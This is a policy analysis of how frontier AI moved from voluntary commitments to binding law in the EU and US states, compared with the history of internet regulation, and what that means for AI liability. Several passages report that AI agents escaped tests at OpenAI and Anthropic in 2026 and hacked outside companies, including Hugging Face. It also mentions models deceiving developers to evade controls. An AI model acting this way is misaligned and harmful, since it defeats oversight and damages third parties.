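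The European hate speech code fits the argument about threats fairly well, since companies' response times improved most while they faced the threat of legislation. But a threat can also weaken because companies respond to it. In the theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. The history of American privacy law looks similar. The FTC waited twice before asking for a general law, and by then opponents could point to real progress.

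Experiments suggest that voluntary action by companies can either weaken or strengthen support for binding regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. However, two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that news of a company changing its practices can increase support for a law requiring the change, depending on people's politics. A voluntary scheme may persuade people that the problem is under control, or that it is serious enough to need a law.

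Governments can better protect against delay by deciding beforehand what will count as failure. The White House set a timetable for privacy codes in 1997 but never specified how many websites had to comply. Germany's justice minister could test companies against a specific promise, and his government's bill followed within months.

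## How far has frontier AI moved from voluntary commitments to law?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. As with the privacy codes of 1997, officials did not say how to judge whether the companies had kept them. Since then the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on the most capable models, though no authority has announced a large penalty under any of these laws. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the White House wants it to override the states' laws.

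### Promises to the White House

The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, pay outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

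*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two of them scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

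The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92 per cent, but many got those points only because they made no image or sound models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other companies.

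These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

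In October 2023 Joe Biden went further and ordered developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments remained in place.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, which 20 eventually signed. Each would publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level.

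Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. By late 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

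The standard was demanding for a young industry, and one of the graders was the lead author of the work it was based on. The study also graded documents, not conduct. But a company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every point would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Since competitors had already made those promises, it is hard to argue that they were impractical.

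A promise that a company "may consider" a pause is as hard to break as a vague privacy policy.

### What Europe requires

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and it came into force that August. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

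A company that offers such a model in Europe must document how it built and tested the model, and give the businesses that build on it the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds four duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
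- assess and reduce serious risks
- protect the model and its weights from theft and attack
- report serious incidents to the authorities.

Independent experts consulted companies and campaign groups, then drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code, and must then give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

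This is co-regulation, much like the Digital Services Act. Companies voluntarily promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and a regulator can now inspect them. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the European market.

The first case may come from accidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the agents hacked four companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations as early as December.

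*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such accidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. If that exemption covers an unreleased model that attacks outsiders, the Commission may have no power over some of the riskiest work these companies do.

### California vetoes one bill and signs another

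State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on frontier AI. The table compares them with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed September 2025, in effect since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Adopt before training | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
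| Outside audit | Every year | Disclose any use of outside assessors | Disclose any use of outside assessors |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

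SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Eight of California's members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that a large one might do only harmless work. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he commissioned a report from outside experts.

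Newsom's objection to size thresholds can't fully explain his decision, because SB 53 has one too. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bigger change was that SB 53 required much less of developers. The law firm ZwillGen lists the requirements that legislators left out, including safety procedures before training, yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the new bill further.

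*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states it studied, where the strictest bills failed and bills close to what companies already did became law.

SB 53 is still useful because it requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially misleading statements about its compliance (GovBuddy, *SB 53*). The developer can't avoid legal risk by promising nothing, as a company often could under American privacy law. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. In July 2025 no major developer published such assessments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

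However, SB 53 lets each company decide how strict its own framework is. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Brad Carson's group ARI, adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, though they too want California to improve its ability to evaluate models.

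### Has anyone enforced these laws?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing the law, and has announced no penalty.

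If a company's wording is ambiguous, the attorney general has to prove what the company promised before proving that it broke the promise. Legislators could have avoided this by writing the required safeguards into the law.

The Hugging Face hack exposed another weakness. California officials said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If a hack injures nobody, developers generally have to report it only if it does damage on the scale of $1 billion or if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

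The hack thus fell close to a gap in both California's law and Europe's. SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, but it sets a very high bar for reportable harm. Under the European code, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches within days, but the Act may not apply to a model still in testing.

Officials used their general powers instead. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but on 24 August its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to learn whether its poor oversight had broken consumer-protection law, according to MLex (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The investigation is part of wider monitoring of AI companies' compliance with California laws, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves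 Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, so it can't have led to a penalty yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it less than three months after California's SB 53 was signed, on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment brought it close to the California law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 and became the first of the three states to require outside audits. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice.

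### Washington and the states

In 2025, before most state AI laws existed, Republicans in Congress tried to block them by putting a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were seeking support for another version, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

Trump then acted alone in December 2025, signing an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't override a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to pass a light national law and preempt "cumbersome" state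 ones.

The administration has become more worried about safety since then. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and officials briefly considered requiring government review of such models before release. Trump's June order made the review voluntary, as CSIS recounts.

That month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The bill would presumably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

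The three-year limit makes the draft easier to accept than a permanent override such as the one in the 2003 spam law, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing more. But three years is a long time in AI, and the companies would probably spend the third year lobbying for an extension.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill they pass still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato Institute), Londono (2026) hopes divided government will produce a light federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

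Trump wants preemption and many Democrats want stronger safety rules, so each side has something to trade. But as with privacy, a deal may get harder as more state laws take effect. SB 53 is already in effect, and the RAISE Act will be too by the time the new Congress can pass anything. Other federal proposals, on liability and government power to block dangerous models, give the parties more to disagree about.

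### Which stage of internet history is this?

The table applies the two lags to AI, in years up to December 2026.

| | Starting point | Binding rule | Enactment lag | Time since, without a large penalty or order under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | April 2021, Commission proposal | June 2024, AI Act | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| California | June 2025, expert report | September 2025, SB 53 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
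| US federal government | No clear finding | None | Not yet measurable | – |

The European starting point is a substitute, as it was for the GDPR, because the Commission had not tested voluntary measures for frontier models in 2021. California's starting point is better but still debatable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and legislators wrote into SB 53 that some developers' voluntary reporting was inadequate. The lag is one year if we count from Newsom's veto message, in which he said that safety protocols "must be adopted".

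No federal agency appears to have made a finding on frontier AI like the FTC's 1998 conclusion on privacy. Congress has gone 3.4 years without passing a frontier AI law, if we count from the White House commitments instead.

Federal AI policy looks most like federal privacy policy in the late 1990s. Companies have published promises, researchers have scored them, and the government still relies on those promises. The states' use of consumer-protection law against OpenAI also resembles the FTC's early privacy cases, though the FTC could point to a specific broken promise.

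On AI, Europe is closer to where it was with the Digital Services Act at the end of 2023. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, about four months after the law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this December, it would be four months after it gained its powers over AI models.

Binding law has come sooner for AI than for most of the internet. The EU adopted its AI Act 11 months after the first White House commitments, and California followed 15 months after that. By contrast, California's general privacy law came 20 years after the FTC's 1998 finding. Legislators had more experience this time, and neither the EU nor California waited for a disaster. The California and New York laws also passed quickly partly because they changed little about what leading companies were already doing.

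The size of the penalties could matter more than the dates. California would need to prove at least 100 violations of SB 53 to collect $100 million, while the European Commission could exceed €100 million with a single fine on any company whose turnover is above about €3.3 billion. The first large penalty under an AI law is therefore more likely to come from the Commission than from California. A state could still win a large penalty first under its consumer-protection law, as New Mexico did against Facebook, if it can show that an AI company misled the public.

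## Does the internet's timetable carry over to frontier AI?

The internet's record is a good guide to the future of frontier AI law only if the two technologies are alike in ways that affect lawmaking. The comparison suggests that legislators will keep passing AI laws sooner than they passed internet laws, but enforcement could easily be as slow as it was for the internet. Whether faster lawmaking is good depends on the drawbacks of regulating early and of regulating late.

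### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it. The policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes his summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." It treats this dilemma as another version of the "pacing problem", in which law changes more slowly than technology. The two are not quite the same, because a faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but would still know very little about a new technology's harms.

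Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gives the example of the Domain Name System, which matches website names to numerical addresses. A different design might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the web. Engineers could have changed the design fairly easily at the start, before the risk was clear, but changing it now is slow and expensive.

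But governments often escape the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation to see when they did. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. They could work out what a new engine would emit, for example, without understanding everything about it. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where accidents were hard to predict but a limited number of skilled operators could add several layers of protection. They had more trouble with broad technologies that nobody could clearly define, and the article lists AI among these.

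A few companies build frontier AI in large data centres, which makes control easier, but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model will do.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. His proposed remedies were to prefer decisions that can be corrected later, keep several options open, and avoid depending on a few very large units. An economy that runs on a handful of companies' models goes against the last remedy.

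### What strict rules cost

The best-known estimate of the damage done by European privacy law comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

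Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the new apps that were never launched matter more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed, so the law put them off launching many future successes as well as failures. Using a model of the market, the economists estimate a long-run fall of 32 per cent in consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay. They did not put a value on better privacy.

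Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced minimum technical standards for apps in December 2017 and carried out its store's first big clean-up in ten years in 2018. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

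This reply seriously weakens the claim about apps that disappeared, but not the one about new apps. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. The decline began before May 2018 in both stores, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or the market was maturing anyway. It is hard to tell which, because the GDPR applied so widely that few unaffected apps were left for comparison. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These losses are real but much smaller than the headline figures, though the survey missed developers who had already given up.

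Research also links GDPR to a fall in start-up funding, though the size is again uncertain. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European companies with American ones. Their early figures showed 17.6 per cent fewer deals and 39.6 per cent less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. The version later published in a journal found a 36 per cent fall in investment, but a 50 per cent rise for start-ups working on privacy and security, according to the IAPP's *Academic report*.

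Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate Europe's loss, because an investment that moves from Berlin to Boston lowers the European total and raises the American one. Some money may well have moved. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors led European deals or funded them alone less often after the GDPR. The data covered 97,717 deals, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

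These studies measure what broad and strict duties cost small companies, not the harm of legislating before lawmakers understand the subject. European legislators adopted the GDPR 21 years after their first general privacy law, so they knew the subject well.

FOSTA, the 2018 exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, is a better example of legislators misjudging what a rule would do. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review of the law by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, found that by March 2021 prosecutors had used the new criminal offence once and no victim had won damages under the accompanying provision. Investigators also found it harder to gather tips and evidence, because advertisers had moved to sites abroad and to social media. The auditors could not separate the law's effect from that of the seizure of Backpage in the month FOSTA was enacted, and the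 seizure probably mattered more.

### What it cost to find out late

Facebook's early years offer unusually good evidence on the other error. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages, until anyone could join in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used a national survey of students to compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that were still waiting. This comparison cancels out national trends and differences that already existed between the colleges.

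Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, or about 22 per cent of the effect that earlier research found for losing a job. That is small for a typical student but large across millions of people. The features at issue in the recent lawsuits can't explain this change, because the Facebook of 2004 had no autoplay, "like" button or phone app. The study covered college students, so it is only indirect evidence about 13-year-olds.

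The harm began in 2004, and the best measurement of it appeared 18 years later. By then Facebook's parent company served billions of people and had already fought off years of proposed regulation. Economists could measure the harm only because Facebook had spread one college at a time. AI companies usually release a model to most of the world on the same day, which leaves no similar group still waiting for it to compare with users. Unless companies release their products in stages or share data, researchers could take even longer to learn about AI's social effects, although the technology moves faster.

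### Four older technologies

Vermeer, who works at the RAND research institute, compares AI with four technologies that governments have already dealt with. The first four rows of the table come from his comparison. The genetic engineering column covers the 1970s, when biologists first agreed on precautions.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
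| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What happened | Ten states acquired weapons, far fewer than officials feared | Private bodies set the standards, mostly with success | US export controls largely collapsed | Researchers observed a voluntary pause, but a later ban did not prevent gene-edited babies |

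He recommends a different model for each of three possible futures. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, governments should borrow from nuclear controls. Internet-style governance suits AI that poses little risk. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, governments should look to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on limits.

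Frontier AI in late 2026 fits the nuclear column better than the internet column, because it is expensive to build and governments can count chips and inspect data centres. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it doesn't need the equipment that trained it. The first row matters most for the timetable. Vermeer found no obvious risk to human safety or national security when the internet began, while with AI people have worried about both from the start. He also wrote in 2024 that catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked the detail that had helped governments agree on nuclear weapons. The hacks of four companies by AI agents in 2026 provide some of that detail, though the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

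Vermeer's comparison can't supply a forecast. He chose these four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and he did not measure how long each set of rules took.

### Which differences change the timetable?

The FTC had to search well over a thousand websites for its first privacy survey. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a few companies to watch, because hardly anyone else can afford to build it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The enforcement lag should be shorter for frontier AI, since companies of that size can't hide abroad like many of Ofcom's targets. But they can afford long appeals, and being easy to find doesn't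 guarantee quick enforcement. The European Commission took more than six years to fine Google over its search business.

Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares chatbots and social networks on 21 features and finds that they share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to users, moderate content and make decisions through hidden processes. Appel concludes that most differences are matters of degree, so regulators can reuse what they have learned from social media about bias, elections and young people.

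That is reasonable for content moderation, but a simple count gives every feature the same weight. A chatbot is itself the user's conversation partner, while a social network passes on what other people wrote, and this difference matters far more in court than the others. American plaintiffs spent about two decades trying to get past Section 230, and they should face less of that delay with AI. Another of Appel's differences could slow enforcement. Social networks usually remove a post after it appears, so its author notices. AI companies shape an answer before the user sees it, often without any sign, and the same question can get a different answer the next time. Investigators will find it harder to prove that a company shaped an answer than that a network removed a post.

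In environmental law, regulation usually falls behind and then catches up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if nature is resilient enough to avoid a sudden collapse in the meantime. Most of the internet's harms were serious for the people affected but left society able to correct its rules. If AI could help someone release a dangerous virus, there might be no time for regulation to catch up before the harm became irreversible. This is a good reason to want a shorter enactment lag but a weaker reason to expect one, because legislators have often acted after a scandal, and a harm of this kind produces no scandal until it is too late.

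In 1997 internet companies mostly asked the government to leave them alone, whereas in 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law. Support like this should shorten the time it takes to pass rules that leading companies can already meet, as it seems to have done in California and New York. It will help less with rules that cost them a lot of money, and a company that asked for a law can still fight a fine under it.

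Rivalry with China makes American laws take longer to enact, because opponents of a bill can say that it would hand China the lead. The strength of that argument depends on how large the American lead is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Comparing two data centres doesn't show each country's total capacity, but the gap suggests that the United States could delay somewhat without losing its lead. Vermeer thinks the race itself might be the greatest source of risk. If both governments came to share that view, rivalry could eventually speed up joint rules, as fear of nuclear war did.

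**Public opinion.** Most Americans told the Pew Research Center in 1999 that the internet had been a change for the better. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. This concern should bring legislation sooner than it came for the internet, though probably not by much. Americans have worried about online privacy since the 1990s, and Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law.

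### Three years in AI

The lags so far are in calendar years, but a three-year wait may matter more when the technology changes quickly. One way to account for this is to look at how far AI costs fall during the wait. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. On average, that cost fell 13-fold a year, which compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. At that rate, an answer that cost a dollar when officials first found a problem would cost about a twentieth of a cent when the law passed three years later.

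The result depends heavily on how fast the cost of matching a given score falls. That cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The second row of the table assumes that the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and stays there in the third year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

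| Assumption | Fall per year | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average | 13-fold | About 2,200-fold |
| A brand-new capability | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | About 1,650-fold |
| A capability already two years old | 4.7-fold | About 100-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 125- to 1,000-fold |

An older estimate from Epoch AI put the fall in price at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Even the lowest figure in the table is enough to change who can afford a capability. If only a large company can pay to run a model that finds software flaws, officials can deal with that company. After a 100-fold fall in price, they may have to deal with small criminal groups as well. Three years of delay can therefore greatly increase the number of actors officials have to deal with.

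The conversion measures the price of doing the same thing, so it does not mean that models become 2,200 times more capable or more dangerous in three years. Cheaper answers also do not make every law out of date, since a ban on misleading customers works just as well at any price. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and companies may also be selling some services at a loss.

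The price of running an old capability is also very weak evidence of what it costs to build the best new model. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen steeply while the price of achieving a given test score has collapsed. Frontier developers can therefore remain few even as last year's abilities spread to everyone. This means rules for developers may stay practical for years, but a rule that depends on a particular ability being rare may fail before anyone enforces it.

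### Should governments wait?

Supporters of waiting can point out that well-informed lawmakers have already guessed wrong about AI. The EU had to expand its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and California's reporting threshold missed the first serious hacks by AI agents. Because AI changes so quickly, legislators also learn more from a year of waiting than they did in the 1990s. In the meantime, attorneys general can use ordinary consumer law, as Alabama's has done. A bad rule is hard to remove once people have organised around it, and nobody can count the products that a strict one prevents.

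The argument for waiting is strong, but it assumes that officials will learn what they need to know simply by waiting, and that mistakes made in the meantime can be corrected. The internet's history gives little support to the first assumption. The public learned what Instagram's owner knew about teenagers through leaked research and legal demands for documents, and an official who waits without the power to demand information may know little more at the end. The second assumption fails for any harm that spreads or kills before a court can act. The total delay is also longer than it appears, because the enforcement lag, which had an estimated median of 5.3 years in the internet cases, is added to the wait.

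The argument for waiting is therefore convincing for detailed rules about how people may use AI, where legislators are most likely to guess wrong and can usually repair the damage later. It is weak for duties to report accidents, open records to inspectors and protect model weights from theft. Those duties cost little compared with what frontier developers already spend, and the first two would produce the knowledge that legislators are waiting for. Waiting to require protection of model weights also risks a theft that no later law can undo, whereas legislators can lower California's reporting threshold next year if it is too high.

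## What does this history imply for AI liability proposals?

In 1996 Congress protected online services from most lawsuits before courts had worked out what those services owed the people they harmed. No statute gives AI developers similar general protection, and the Trump administration says it wants them to pay for harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing law will achieve this better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that some legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough.

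The internet's history offers evidence for both supporters and critics of AI liability. Lawsuits imposed terms on Meta that Congress never had, but only after injured people had waited many years. Courts also cannot collect more than a company owns.

### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's answers?

Section 230 protects a service only when the information comes from "another information content provider", and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider. It therefore protects OpenAI from liability for a libel that ChatGPT writes only if OpenAI had no part in creating the words.

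Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. A legislator's comment 27 years later doesn't bind a court, but the statute's words "in part" support him.

A contrary argument is that the chatbot is a separate speaker. Google trained its Gemini model but can't predict every answer, so perhaps Gemini is the other provider. The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that protecting Google on that basis would leave a libelled person with nobody to sue. Jess Miers, another law professor, rejects the premise, arguing that developers control their chatbots tightly and that the answers reflect the developers' choices.

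A better argument relies on the user's prompt. Somebody who tricks a chatbot into writing a threat has helped to create it, and Eric Goldman suggests that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators. But a co-creator is still responsible "in part", so this argument doesn't give the company Section 230 protection either. It works better as a defence under ordinary negligence law. Miers thinks it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

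Some uses are closer to hosting, such as an AI search tool that reproduces a paragraph from a website word for word. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in 2023 to remove Section 230 protection from AI companies in any case involving "the use or provision of generative AI", according to the Benton Institute's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. Reason calls a blanket exclusion a mistake that would drive small companies out. The bill's wording looks too broad, since a forum that used AI to translate its members' posts might lose protection for the posts themselves. Courts can probably reach sensible results with Section 230 as written.

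Section 230 matters even less for AI agents. A claim that an agent broke into somebody's computer has nothing to do with publishing.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence law, an injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company fails to take reasonable care if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, a company should spend $1 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million accident, because the expected loss is $5 million.

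Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. It also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, since it will pay even for accidents that no precaution could have prevented.

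Product liability applies to manufacturers and combines strict liability with negligence. A manufacturer is strictly liable for an item that leaves the factory defective, but for a dangerous design many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, a test close to negligence. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn. The Future of Life Institute says that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, and proposes that states settle the question by statute.

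AI agents fit none of this well. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and perhaps no human intended for OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that the law might hold nobody responsible. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong. Software cannot commit a tort because it has no legal duties to breach.

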